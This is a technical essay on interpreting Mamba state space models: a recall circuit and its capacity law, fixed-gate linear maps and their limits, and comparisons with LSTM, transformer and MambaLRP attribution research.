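Gu and Dao describe a selective B as finer control over whether an input enters the memory. In this circuit, B has the more specific function of determining the column where the layer stores a value, and C determines the column it reads from.

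This version never makes a mistake, but with a vocabulary of 1024 it needs 1024 modes, while a Mamba-1 layer usually has 16. The second version therefore replaces the separate coordinates with short codes. W_E gives each token a code of D numbers, and W_B and W_C compress the codes of keys and queries further, to N numbers. Random codes of D numbers overlap by only about 1/√D, so a query matches its own key with a weight near 1 and other keys with weights near 0. If the codes for "cat" and "dog" overlap by 0.2, the query "dog" retrieves 3 with weight 1 and 6 with weight 0.2, so 3 still has the larger weight.

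Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, a data structure that stores each item under a short code computed from its key. For a vocabulary of 1024, the full table of keys and values has over a million entries, while the compressed table has 1024 entries when D = 64 and N = 16.

They looked for this table in trained models by multiplying the memory by matrices that translate channels and modes back into vocabulary entries. The raw memory looked random, but the translated memory closely resembled the table of pairs in the prompt. They showed this in pictures and did not measure how closely the two matched.

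### Two matrices that depend only on the weights

The hand-built weights themselves are unlikely to appear in a trained model, because many different sets of weights compute the same thing. For any rotation Q, replacing W_E with QᵀW_E, W_in with W_inQ and W_out with QᵀW_out changes all three matrices but none of the outputs. Koren and colleagues therefore compare products of weights that such rotations leave unchanged:

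```
Ê     =  ( diag(w₁) W_in W_E  |  diag(w₀) W_in W_E )

G_kq  =  Êᵀ W_Bᵀ W_C Ê
G_vv  =  W_Eᵀ W_out Ê

logits(t)  =  Σ_s≤t  [ ξ(s)ᵀ G_kq ξ(t) ] · G_vv ξ(s)
```

The vector ξ(t) stacks token(t−1) on top of token(t), and w₁ and w₀ hold each channel's convolution weights for the previous and current tokens. The bracket is the scalar token weight α(t,s). G_kq scores pairs of source and reader and corresponds to a transformer's QK circuit. G_vv maps a source to logits and corresponds to the OV circuit. Without the decays between W_B and W_C in a full Mamba-1 layer, these two matrices and the tokens determine the output.

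G_kq has four blocks because the source and the reader each contribute a previous and a current token. If the trained model uses the circuit above, only one block should be nonzero.

| | Reader's previous token | Reader's current token |
|---|---|---|
| Source's previous token | 0 | identity |
| Source's current token | 0 | 0 |

G_vv should be zero for the source's previous token and the identity for its current token. (Koren and colleagues print G_kq with the identity in the opposite corner, but their definitions and their description of the result both put it where the table does.)

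In simplified models trained on the multi-query task, Koren and colleagues report that the weights have this structure "almost precisely", with every other entry close to zero. They support this with heat maps for several values of D and N, but again give no numerical measure of the fit.

The nonzero blocks are also more complex than an identity matrix, which is useful because the layer stores every pair of neighbouring tokens. After "cat 6 dog 3", for example, its memory also contains "dog" stored under "6". The trained models give keys and values codes that point in orthogonal directions, so a query, which is always a key, never matches an entry stored under a value. If two keys are adjacent, the layer stores one under the other, but reading it out raises no value's logit. Only key–value pairs can then interfere with each other.

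### How many pairs fit

The circuit leads to a formula for how often recall succeeds. The right value gets a logit of about 1, and every other logit would be 0 without overlap between the codes, which adds noise from two sources. Each stored pair contributes the product of two small overlaps, one between keys with variance 1/N and one between values with variance 1/D, so N_f pairs add a variance of N_f/(ND). The code of the retrieved value also overlaps with the codes of other vocabulary entries, which adds a variance of 1/D.

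The right value must beat about V noisy competitors, and the largest of V draws from a normal distribution is typically about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above the mean. This gives the recall law,

```
p(recall)  ≈  Φ( √( ND / (a·N_f + N) )  −  √( 2 ln V ) )
```

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first root is the signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The constant a counts the interfering pairs per fact. It is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for the multi-query task, where random tokens between the queries sometimes form extra key–value pairs by accident.

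With V = 1024, N_f = N = 16 and a = 1, the second root is 3.72. If D = 64, the first root is √(1024/32) = 5.66, the difference is 1.93, and the predicted accuracy is 0.97. If D = 32, the first root is 4, the difference is 0.28, and the predicted accuracy falls to 0.61. The next table gives the same calculation for the other values of a in the study.

| Model and task | a | D = 16 | D = 32 | D = 64 |
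|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built random codes, one query | 2 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Trained simplified layer, one query | 1 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Trained simplified layer, many queries | 5/4 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Trained full Mamba layer, many queries | about 5/8, fitted | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The first two rows show that a doubles when keys are not separated from values, because entries stored under values then interfere too.

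Koren and colleagues trained simplified layers over a grid of D and N, and accuracy plotted against the first root fell close to a single curve of the predicted shape. The shape is more reliable than the exact values. The term √(2 ln V) is only the leading part of their estimate for the largest competitor. Including the next part lowers the estimate from 3.72 to 3.12 and raises the prediction for D = 32 from 0.61 to 0.81. In larger tests, with vocabularies of up to 50,000 and contexts of up to 4000 tokens, accuracy depended on vocabulary size about 1.2 to 1.6 times as strongly as the law predicts.

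Koren and colleagues also derive a stricter condition that guarantees the right answer on every prompt. For V = 1024 and 16 pairs, with D = N, it requires both to be about 2900. The condition isn't useful at this scale because the uncompressed circuit is already perfect at 1024.

The law says that ND must grow in proportion to N_f ln V. This is the slowest possible growth for any recurrent model with a fixed memory, because the memory has to hold enough bits to identify every value. The example has 16 values at 9 bits each, so it needs at least 144 bits, while a layer with D = 64 has 2048 numbers in its memory. The circuit's memory therefore grows at the best possible rate, but it is far larger than the minimum.

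The law extends to several layers if N counts the modes in all layers. On the multi-query task, one layer with 12 modes, two with 6 each, three with 4 each and four with 3 each all reached an accuracy of about 0.38. In the construction behind this result, each layer does its own lookup and adds the answer to the residual stream. That answer doesn't affect key matching in later layers, because it is a value. The two-layer terms in the path expansion therefore contribute little compared with the one-layer terms.

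### What the simplified layer leaves out

The theory leaves out the step size, the decay, the SiLU and the gate, which prevent a real Mamba layer from having a single matrix like G_kq. To test whether recall needs them, Koren and colleagues removed components one after another from a one-layer Mamba and retrained it each time. The task had 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 128, and the layer had D = 64 and N = 16.

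| Model | Accuracy on many queries |
|---|---|
| Mamba layer without layer normalisation | 1.00 |
| Also without decay | 1.00 |
| Also without the output gate | 1.00 |
| Also without the SiLU | 1.00 |
| Also with the convolution cut from 4 tokens to 2 | 1.00 |
| With the convolution cut to 1 token | 0.06 |

Without a view of the previous token, the layer can't match values to keys. It still stores which values occurred, and guessing among the 16 gives a score of 0.06. The convolution is therefore essential to the one-layer solution. The perfect scores in the other rows are weaker evidence that the removed parts don't matter, because the task is easy for a layer of this size. The recall law predicts about 0.99 even for the simplified layer, so the gate and the decay could barely improve the score.

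Closer to the capacity limit, the full layer does better than the simplified one. Its accuracies follow the same curve only if a is about half as large, a value that Koren and colleagues fitted to the data rather than derived. For both kinds of model, they report the best accuracy among several training runs because they wanted to measure what a layer can store, so a typical run may do worse than the law predicts. A matching accuracy curve also doesn't show that the full layer uses the same circuit, because other mechanisms could have the same memory limit. They computed G_kq and G_vv for the simplified layer only, and present the shared bottleneck as a hypothesis for future work.

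The clearest limitation of the simplified single layer is that it cannot forget old values. In a variant of the task, each key appears several times with different values and the model must return the latest one. The simplified layer adds every new value to the same column without removing the old one, so it does no better than guessing among the stored values, and its accuracy with two values per key is about one half. Trained models with two layers solve this variant because the first layer can read out the stored value and the second can write the difference between the new value and the old one.

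A decay would not obviously solve the problem in a single layer. A large step size would also weaken the values of other keys, and the step size can't depend on whether a key already has a value, since the layer's selection values don't depend on its memory.

Other work on recall does cover forgetting. According to Koren and colleagues, Le Corre, Huang and Bietti probed a simplified Mamba on recall with a small vocabulary in a 2025 workshop paper. They identified write, read and forget behaviours but did not study capacity. In *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, Huang, Sarabia and colleagues show that a selective layer can counteract the decay of its memory as it reads, and they construct exact recall solutions for Mamba and Mamba-2. Koren and colleagues report that the Mamba construction needs as many modes as there are possible keys, so the example above, with 512 keys, would need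 512 modes instead of 16.

Ordinary language models provide only indirect evidence. Koren and colleagues gave pretrained Mamba-2 models, with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, lists of random eight-letter keys and five-digit values. Accuracy fell as the lists grew. The largest model did best, but the smaller ones did not rank consistently by size. These results are consistent with some kind of memory limit, but they don't test the circuit.

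### Where the key meets its value

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, studied recall with a different method. They trained small models on prompts with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8192, then gave them prompts in which they had replaced the relevant key. They overwrote one internal vector at a time with its value from the original prompt and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They began with the inputs to the second layer.

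| Vector restored | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| None, original prompt | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| None, key replaced | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| At the key | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| At the value | 100.0% | 5.4% |
| At the query | 4.3% | 90.3% |

These figures are for the widest models, with 256 dimensions. In the transformer, the first layer moves information about the key to the value, as in an induction head, and a later layer looks up that information there. In Mamba, the first layer finishes the lookup before the second layer starts, which fits a one-layer circuit. Arora and colleagues also found that Mamba fails at this task when its convolution covers one token, and that accuracy jumps when it covers two.

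Arora and colleagues disagree with Koren and colleagues about where the pairing happens. In the hand-built circuit, the key and value meet at the value's position. When Arora and colleagues restored the convolution's output, only one of the ten models that had learned the task carried the key's information to the value. In the other nine, the information arrived at the next key. In "cat 6 dog 3", "cat" and "6" would meet at "dog".

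The length of the convolution may explain the difference. Arora and colleagues used Mamba's default of four tokens, so the convolution at "dog" covers both "cat" and "6". The simplified layer's convolution covers only two tokens, so it can only pair a value with the key just before it. With a longer convolution, ξ would have to stack more tokens, and G_kq and G_vv would have different nonzero blocks. One could still read them from the weights, but nobody seems to have done this.

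A similar shift occurs in a language model not trained for recall. The abstract of Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's study, as listed by the research training programme MATS, reports evidence that the convolutions in layer 39 move names one position forward.

The one-layer circuit depends on keys and values being close together, and in ordinary text they often aren't. Arora and colleagues therefore built a second task from randomly generated tree-structured strings, in which the distance between a key and its value varies. Mamba still learned this task without a convolution, giving the right answer a probability of 93.4%. It used a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's, in which the key's information first moves to the value. This mechanism again depends on composition between layers, which G_kq and G_vv for a single layer can't describe.

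### Setting the match before training

If recall works by matching C with B, making the two similar from the start should help a model learn it. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, tried this by initializing W_C as the average of W_B and a random matrix, so that W_CᵀW_B is roughly an identity matrix. A token then matches earlier tokens whose vectors resemble its own. They also initialized the decay factors and step sizes close to 1, and the convolution to pass each token through unchanged.

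The main test was copying strings of 50 tokens, using 24-layer models and ten training runs for each of the 16 combinations. For Mamba-2, matching W_B and W_C helped even without the other changes. Adding decay factors near 1 and the identity convolution helped further, and many runs reached 100% accuracy. For Mamba-1, only the decay factors near 1 made a significant difference. Matching W_B and W_C had a tiny effect, and the identity convolution seemed to do some harm.

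These results support the match as a mechanism in Mamba-2 more than in Mamba-1. They also concern a different circuit from the recall circuit. An identity W_CᵀW_B links a token to similar tokens, and Trockman and colleagues assume that earlier layers have already marked each position in a way that makes this link useful for copying. The recall circuit needs W_CᵀW_B to link the channels that hold the current token to those that hold the previous one. Both circuits have a memory that hardly decays. This slow decay is an assumption of the simplified recall layer, and in Mamba-1 it was the change that helped copying most.

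## Does the fixed-gate map explain the layer or move the difficulty into the selection?

In the simplified recall layer, two matrices computed from the weights give every token weight on every prompt. A full Mamba layer has no such pair, so an interpreter has to record its token weights anew for each text. A sceptic can object that the resulting map leaves out the part of the layer that most needs explaining:

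1. To explain a layer is to know how its output changes when its input changes.
2. The fixed-gate map reproduces the layer only at the gates recorded on one text. (The gates here are all the recorded multipliers: the selection values, the output gate and the sigmoids of the SiLU.)
3. The gates change with the input, and much of what the layer does consists of changing them.

If all this is right, the map makes the layer look simple by moving the hard part into the computation of the gates.

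### Every function is linear at a single input

Linearity with some values held fixed is not a special property, because any function can have it. Take a function f and an input vector x other than zero, and define

```
M(x)  =  f(x) xᵀ / (xᵀx)          so that          M(x) x  =  f(x)
```

Suppose f multiplies two numbers and the input is (3, 4). The output is 12 and M is (1.44, 1.92), which splits the 12 into 4.32 and 7.68. But the maps (4, 0) and (0, 3) also give exactly 12 at this input, and each attributes all of it to one of the two numbers.

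For any causal layer with channel input x and output y, the matrix with entries y(t)x(s) / Σ_r≤t x(r)² for s ≤ t, and zero for s > t, reproduces the output and depends on the text. Zimerman and colleagues point out that the mixing of tokens can always be written as a matrix to first order, and they reserve the word "attention" for layers whose matrix depends on the data. That excludes the older state space models in their natural form, but a matrix can depend on the data without being informative.

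Networks built from ReLUs, which pass positive numbers and set negative ones to zero, are a less artificial case. Once an interpreter records which units are positive, the rest of the network is linear apart from the biases. A small change to the input usually leaves the same units positive, and the frozen map then predicts its effect exactly. Mamba's gates are smooth functions of x(t), so almost any change shifts them a little, and the fixed-gate map can mispredict the effect of even a tiny change.

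The fixed-gate map still contains more information than the trivial one. In the earlier three-token example, the fixed-gate map splits the output of 1.737 into 1.637, 0 and 0.1, while the trivial map splits it into 1.390, 0 and 0.347. If an experimenter changes the first input from 2 to 4 after the layer has computed its selection values, the recurrence returns 3.375. The fixed-gate map predicts this value, while the trivial map predicts 3.127. The fixed-gate map correctly predicts the output for any such change in the channel inputs, whatever its size, as long as the selection values don't change. This experiment can be run on an actual layer because Mamba's selection values don't depend on the layer's memory.

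The fixed-gate map also consists largely of matrices that are the same for every text (W_in, W_out, W_B, W_C and the decay constants A), whereas nothing in the trivial map carries over to another text.

The map does not simplify the layer in size, since in mamba-370m it needs six times as many recorded numbers per token as the residual stream has. But the recorded selection values vary less freely than their count suggests, because they are all computed from 96 numbers that are linear in x(t): 16 for B, 16 for C and 64 for the step sizes. The output gate has no such bottleneck.

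### A token that contributes nothing and erases the rest

The sceptic's strongest evidence is a token that changes the output without contributing to it. In the three-token example, this happens when Δ at token 2 rises from 0.1 to 3 and everything else stays the same.

| | Δ(2) = 0.1 | Δ(2) = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of token 1 | 1.637 | 0.090 |
| Contribution of token 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution of token 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
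| Output at token 3 | 1.737 | 0.190 |

Token 2 contributes nothing in either column because its input to this channel is 0. But with the larger step, only 5% of the memory remains after token 2, and the output drops by 1.547. Each column gives the exact fixed-gate contributions for its own text, but neither shows the drop as a contribution from token 2.

Δ(2) can change while the channel's own input stays at 0, because the step size depends on all 2048 channels. Suppose the softplus for this channel receives −2.25, which gives a step of 0.1, and another channel contributes to the softplus input with a weight of 2.6. If that other channel's value rises from 0 to 2, the softplus receives 2.95 and the step becomes 3. The map may credit token 2 with an effect in the other channel, but it doesn't credit token 2 with the loss in this one.

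In softmax attention, one token can also weaken another. In the earlier softmax example, a new token with a high score cut the first token's weight from 0.88 to 0.47. The cut would be the same if the new token's value vector were zero and it contributed nothing to the output. However, the new token needs a weight of 0.47 to do this, and that weight is visible in the attention pattern. A Mamba token can erase the memory with a token weight of exactly zero, because setting B(2) = 0 would not change the output in the table.

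An interpreter who keeps the recorded step sizes along with the map can still tell which token erased token 1. Token 1's decay depends on the accumulated step, which is now 3.1, and token 2 contributes 3 of that. This attribution is exact because the accumulated step is a sum over tokens, but it doesn't explain what about token 2 made its step so large.

### Recorded gates are not constant gates

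Fixing the gates at their recorded values leaves the output unchanged, but replacing them with the same constants for every token gives a different model. In the three-token example, the average step is 0.4. With that step for all three tokens, token 1 would contribute 0.359 and token 3 would contribute 0.4, so the output would be 0.759 instead of 1.737.

Fixing the gates and removing them are easy to confuse, since both produce something called a linear model. A fixed-gate map contains the gates' values, so its exactness doesn't show that the gates are unimportant. Training models without the gates can show how much they matter. In Gu and Dao's test with marked tokens, a block without selection did far worse than one with it.

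Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) made a similar comparison on text in *Input Switched Affine Networks*. Their recurrent network has no nonlinearity between its steps, but each input character selects its own matrix for updating the memory. Trained on Wikipedia text with a 27-character alphabet, it reached 1.58 bits per character (lower is better), as good as an LSTM with the same number of parameters. A linear network with one matrix for all characters got 3.1, however large they made it, which is barely better than the 3.3 of a naive Bayes model that treats the earlier characters as independent evidence. Adding a nonlinear read-out to the linear network improved it only to 2.15. So almost all of the switched network's ability to use the order and combination of characters depends on the switching, which supports the sceptic's third premise.

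### Counting one input three times

How much credit a token gets also depends on whether the gates count as part of its influence. In a layer with a constant Δ and no biases, direct term D or output gate, the output is a sum of products C(t)·B(s)·x(s), scaled by constants. Each of the three factors is linear in x, so the layer is cubic in its input, and doubling x everywhere multiplies the output by eight.

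Gradient × input, a common way to assign credit, multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. For a linear function without a constant term, these products sum to the output. For a function whose terms are all cubic, they sum to three times the output, by a theorem of Euler's, because each term is counted once for each of its three factors. The fixed-gate shares sum to the output.

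In a small example with one channel, one mode, no decay, Δ = 1, and B and C both equal to the input, the output at token 2 is x(2)·(x(1)² + x(2)²). With x(1) = 2 and x(2) = 1, the output is 5.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-gate shares | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient × input | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Gradient × input, divided by 3 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 5 |
| Drop in output when the input is set to 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

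The fixed-gate map gives token 2 a fifth of the credit, but the output would be 0 without that token, because it supplies the read value C. The fixed-gate shares count only the value that the layer carries. Gradient × input also counts the token's part in B and C, and dividing the result by three splits each product equally among its factors. Kakati and Puhan's *MambaLIFT* also splits the write term equally. A product has no unique division among its factors, so none of these methods gives the true share.

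In a real layer, Δ passes through a softplus and an exponential, so the ratio is not exactly three and varies from text to text. The gap widens with depth. Two stacked cubic layers contain terms of degree nine, and 48 contain terms of degree 3⁴⁸, or about 8 × 10²², while the fixed-gate expansion stays linear at any depth. Linear attention is also cubic, for the same reason.

### Gates one can tabulate, and gates that depend on the memory

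The argument that the fixed-gate map moves the difficulty into the selection depends on the gates being hard to understand. Two older recurrent networks have exact decompositions much like Mamba's, but the gates are easy to understand in one and hard in the other.

In the network of Foerster and colleagues, the update is h(t) = W h(t−1) + b, where the current character selects both W and b. Unrolling it gives the logits as a sum with one term for each earlier character:

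```
logits(t)   =  b_out  +  Σ_s≤t  κ(t,s)

κ(t,s)      =  W_out · W[x(t)] · … · W[x(s+1)] · b[x(s)]
```

The contribution κ(t,s) depends on the character at s and everything after it, but not on anything before it. After "annual reve", for example, the letters "reve" alone would lead the network to predict "r", as in "reverse". The contributions of "annual" add up to a push towards "n", as in "revenue", which is enough to change the prediction.

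The 27 matrices are a complete table of the gates. Each has 216 × 216 entries, and together they hold 99% of the network's parameters. The gates' values at each step depend only on the current character. For a small task, Foerster and colleagues understood the whole table. They trained a network with 35 memory units to count how deeply two kinds of brackets are nested. In a suitable basis, the network uses only 24 dimensions. The matrix for an opening square bracket raises that bracket's count by one, up to a maximum of five, and leaves the other count alone. This account also covers strings that nobody has run through the network, so it satisfies the sceptic's first premise.

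The table becomes a problem as the vocabulary grows. When Foerster and colleagues used the 729 pairs of characters as tokens, an LSTM with the same number of parameters did better, at 3.4 bits per pair against 3.55 for their network. On a larger body of text, the LSTM reached 1.1 bits per character and their best network 1.36. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a table of 216 × 216 matrices would have 2.3 billion entries.

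LSTMs are at the other end. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, unrolled the LSTM's memory cell c in the same way:

```
c(T)  =  Σ_s≤T  f(T) ⊙ … ⊙ f(s+1) ⊙ i(s) ⊙ c̃(s)
```

Here f is the forget gate, i the input gate and c̃ the candidate content the network may write. The product of forget gates corresponds to Mamba's decay. But f, i and c̃ all depend on the previous hidden state, so the term labelled with word s also reflects all the words before s. Fixing the gates here therefore fixes the results of the recurrence that one wants to explain.

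Murdoch and Szlam's decomposition is exact but, as Foerster and colleagues point out, not unique. Murdoch and Szlam give two versions. One credits each word with the change in the cell when the network reads it, and the other also applies the later forget gates. Leaving out the forget gates produced many false positives, words that looked important but weren't. To test the scores, they collected short phrases that scored highly across many documents and built a classifier that only looks for these phrases.

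| Classifier | Yelp reviews | Film reviews | Questions about films |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% | 80.1% |
| Phrases, with later forget gates | 86.5% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Phrases, without them | 81.2% | 77.4% | 69.4% |
| Phrases from gradients | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.4% |

Counting the forget gates helps on two of the three tasks. Applying the phrases to documents that weren't used to choose them is a better test than a heatmap. The rules still score 6 to 11 points below the LSTM, and one likely reason is that a phrase's effect depends on the surrounding text. One negative review contains the words "is a great", but they describe a subject that the film wasted.

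Mamba falls between these two networks.

| Model | What its gates depend on | Can tokens before s change what s contributes? |
|---|---|---|
| Input-switched network | the current token | no |
| Mamba, first layer | the current token and up to three before it | only those in the convolution window |
| Mamba, deeper layer | the layer's input at the same positions | yes, through the layers below |
| LSTM | the current token and the previous hidden state | yes, within the same layer |

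The first Mamba layer is close to a network that Foerster and colleagues proposed as future work, in which groups of two or three tokens determine the weights. In mamba-370m the convolution effectively covers three tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 has 1.25 × 10¹⁴ triples. A table of the gates for every triple would be too large to write out, but a short formula gives the gates for any one of them.

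The best reply to the sceptic, in Mamba's case, is that the fixed-gate map exactly describes the layer's memory. Memory is usually the difficult part of a recurrent layer, because the effects of many tokens mix there over many steps. The map leaves out the selection, which in Mamba is a shallow function with no recurrence, whereas in an LSTM the part left out is as hard as the original problem. The reply is weaker for deeper layers, because the input to their selection function depends on all the layers below.

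### Transformers have the same gap

Frozen attention patterns raise the same objection, which researchers at Anthropic encountered when they scaled the approach up. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a transformer's MLP layers with a trained substitute made of features, units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. With the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed for a given prompt, features affect each other linearly, and one can graph their effects from the prompt to the answer.

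The graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. One prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later ends on a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is central to induction. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer B to the tokens around option B, without showing how the model determined that B was correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless". They also give cases where the graphs help because attention is not the crux of the computation, such as when the model builds an acronym from the initials of a made-up organisation.

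So whether the fixed-gate map explains anything depends on the question. It fully accounts for which earlier token supplied a copied name, but it contains no information about why the model copied that name and not another. The sceptic's first premise holds for the second question but is too strict for the first.

A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) started to fill the gap. Before the softmax, an attention score is linear in each of two vectors, one at the reading token and one at the source token. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each vector, and the largest terms show which pairs made the head attend to the source.

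For the Aunt Sally prompt, they found that the important heads combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. They tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped answering "Sally" and produced generic aunt names. The intervention changes why the heads attend to "Sally" but not the value they carry from it, so it tests the part of the computation that a frozen attention pattern omits.

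For the multiple-choice question, a "correct answer" feature on the right option draws the attention. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by moving the feature to other options, but they couldn't trace in detail how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because their features failed to capture parts of the graph. They also note that the pairs explain a score, but the softmax makes positions compete, and the method does not automatically find positions that mattered because they lost that competition.

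Their successor tool is more encouraging on single examples than on general rules. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps with rhymes. At "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", because its query and key match on the sound at the end of the line. It then copies what it finds there, as an ordinary induction head would. The head is unusual only in how it chooses the position, and a frozen pattern would show only an ordinary copy, so the sceptic is right about this head.

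Another head attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs look the same across examples and suggest a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that was not visible in the attention patterns or the feature pairs. Explaining the gates on many separate texts may therefore not give a rule that holds for new ones.

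One alternative is to look for the rule in the weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the score as a sum over feature pairs, where each term multiplies two activations by a number that depends only on the weights. Another is to look for the directions that carry a given relation. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compute the same statistic for queries paired with keys that match them on one property and for queries paired with keys that differ only in that property. Subtracting one from the other isolates the directions in which the head compares the property.

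They checked this on small attention heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties. Swapping two items' coordinates in both sets of directions moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random directions moved much less. On language models, the method splits a score into parts due to known properties and an unexplained remainder. A person must choose the property in advance, and the method recovers the properties poorly when a head has too few dimensions to keep them apart.

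Others train replacement attention layers whose units are easier to interpret, but the difficulty can remain. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), many units share one QK circuit, which casts doubt on whether one can understand them separately. Early attempts to find units that use query or key composition failed.

### What explaining Mamba's gates would take

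The expansion into feature pairs carries over to Mamba, because the match between a reading token and a writing token is also linear on each side. If x(t) is a sum of feature directions vᵢ with activations zᵢ(t), then for Mamba-1

```
C(t)·B(s)       =  Σᵢ Σⱼ  zᵢ(t) zⱼ(s) · ( vᵢᵀ W_Cᵀ W_B vⱼ )

Δₑ(k)           =  softplus(  Σⱼ zⱼ(k) · (row e of W_Δ)·vⱼ  +  bₑ  )
```

The bracket in the match depends only on the weights. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token, and if Mamba had as many, a pair of tokens would have about 10,000 terms. In Mamba-1, each term splits into 16, because the modes decay at different rates between the two tokens.

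The step size is easier to attribute. It depends on one token at a time, so it has a hundred terms instead of 10,000, and their sum passes through a single softplus. In the eraser example, these terms would identify the other channel, whose value raised the softplus's input by 5.2. Mamba also has no softmax, so the competition between positions that Kamath and colleagues could not attribute doesn't arise in this form. Tokens weaken each other only through the accumulated step, to which each token contributes separately.

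However, the match may cause trouble because it is narrow, with only 16 numbers on each side for all the channels. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, heads with 8 or 16 dimensions mixed the two properties when the properties needed more dimensions than the head had. They suspect that the softmax makes this mixing tolerable by giving the best match a clear lead over the others. Mamba has no softmax here, so it may mix properties less, or mixing may harm it more, and the experiments on transformers can't show which.

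The output gate and the sigmoids add their own sums, one for each channel, and explaining the gates of one layer shifts the question to the layers below. A channel in layer 30 may have a large step because an earlier layer wrote a feature at that token. The fixed-gate map of the earlier layer shows where it got the feature, given its own gates, which also need explaining. This chain ends, because every step goes down at least one layer and the gates of the first layer depend on a few tokens. But each step multiplies the number of terms and each approximation adds an error. Errors of this sort prevented Kamath and colleagues from seeing how Claude had recognised the right year.

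## How fixed-gate accounts fare when the input is changed

The sceptic's first premise is that explaining a layer means knowing how its output changes with its input. When the input changes, the output changes both because the values passing through the gates are new and because the gates themselves change. The fixed-gate map predicts only the effect of the new values. To measure how much of the real change it misses, an experiment has to change the values while holding the gates fixed, or the reverse. Most published experiments on Mamba let both change at once.

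### What selection adds in training

Gu and Dao trained versions of Mamba in which only one of Δ, B and C depends on the input. They compared these versions by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, and found that input dependence matters most for Δ. This fits Δ's role in both writing and forgetting.

The ablation measures how much selection helps a model that trains with it. A model that trains with a constant B can adjust its other weights to compensate, so its perplexity doesn't show how much B varies in the full model, or how badly a map with B held fixed would mispredict that model. The ranking may not carry over either, because even if Δ helps training most, swapping one name for another in a prompt could affect the output mainly through B or the values.

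### Ranking tokens with the selection values held fixed

MambaLRP, the attribution method that Kakati and Puhan adapted to VMamba, starts from gradient × input, which also counts a token's effect on the gates. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) showed in *MambaLRP* that the resulting token shares don't add up to the output because of the block's SiLU, selective recurrence and output gate. They changed how credit is assigned backward through each of these parts, but not the forward computation. The backward pass treats the sigmoid in the SiLU and the selection values as constants.

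A Mamba block multiplies the recurrence's output by a gate. MambaLRP sends half of the credit back through each factor, whereas a strict fixed-gate map would give the gate no credit. The gate at a token reads only that token's own residual stream, so under MambaLRP half the credit for what a layer writes there stays with that token. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried holding one of the two factors constant, and report that it worked less well than the even split.

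They tested the method much as the heatmap studies had, replacing the most relevant parts of the input first in one run and the least relevant first in another. They measured the area between the two curves of the model's score for its predicted class, where a larger area is better. The model recomputes all its gates after each replacement, so the test shows whether a ranking made with fixed selection values predicts what happens when those values can change.

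| Method | Film reviews, Mamba 2.8B | Medical biographies, Mamba 2.8B | Images, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Token weights combined with gradients | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| Baseline with a special rule for normalisation only | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

Gradient × input did no better than a random order, and did much worse on the medical biographies. To see which rule matters most, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left out each rule in turn. On images, the score fell from 4.715 to 4.618 without the SiLU rule, to 4.022 without the gate rule and to 0.144 without the rule for the selection values. On film reviews, it fell from 1.978 to 1.943, 1.721 and 0.577, in the same order. The drop without the selection-value rule probably overstates that rule's importance, because the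 baseline, which uses none of the three rules, still scores 2.548 on images. The effect of leaving out one rule evidently depends on which others are in use.

These results favour holding selection values fixed when ranking tokens. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but the test replaces whole tokens or patches, and a gate's response to a small change may not predict its response to a large one. However, the test uses only the order of the tokens, so a method could rank them correctly and still be far off about how much each one matters.

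The test includes tokens that erase memory without contributing anything, like token 2 in the earlier example. A fixed-gate ranking would put such a token near the bottom, yet replacing it would change the output a lot. If many important tokens behaved this way, MambaLRP would probably not have scored so well. Its score is therefore some evidence that such tokens are uncommon in classification, but it is little evidence about tasks that depend on forgetting.

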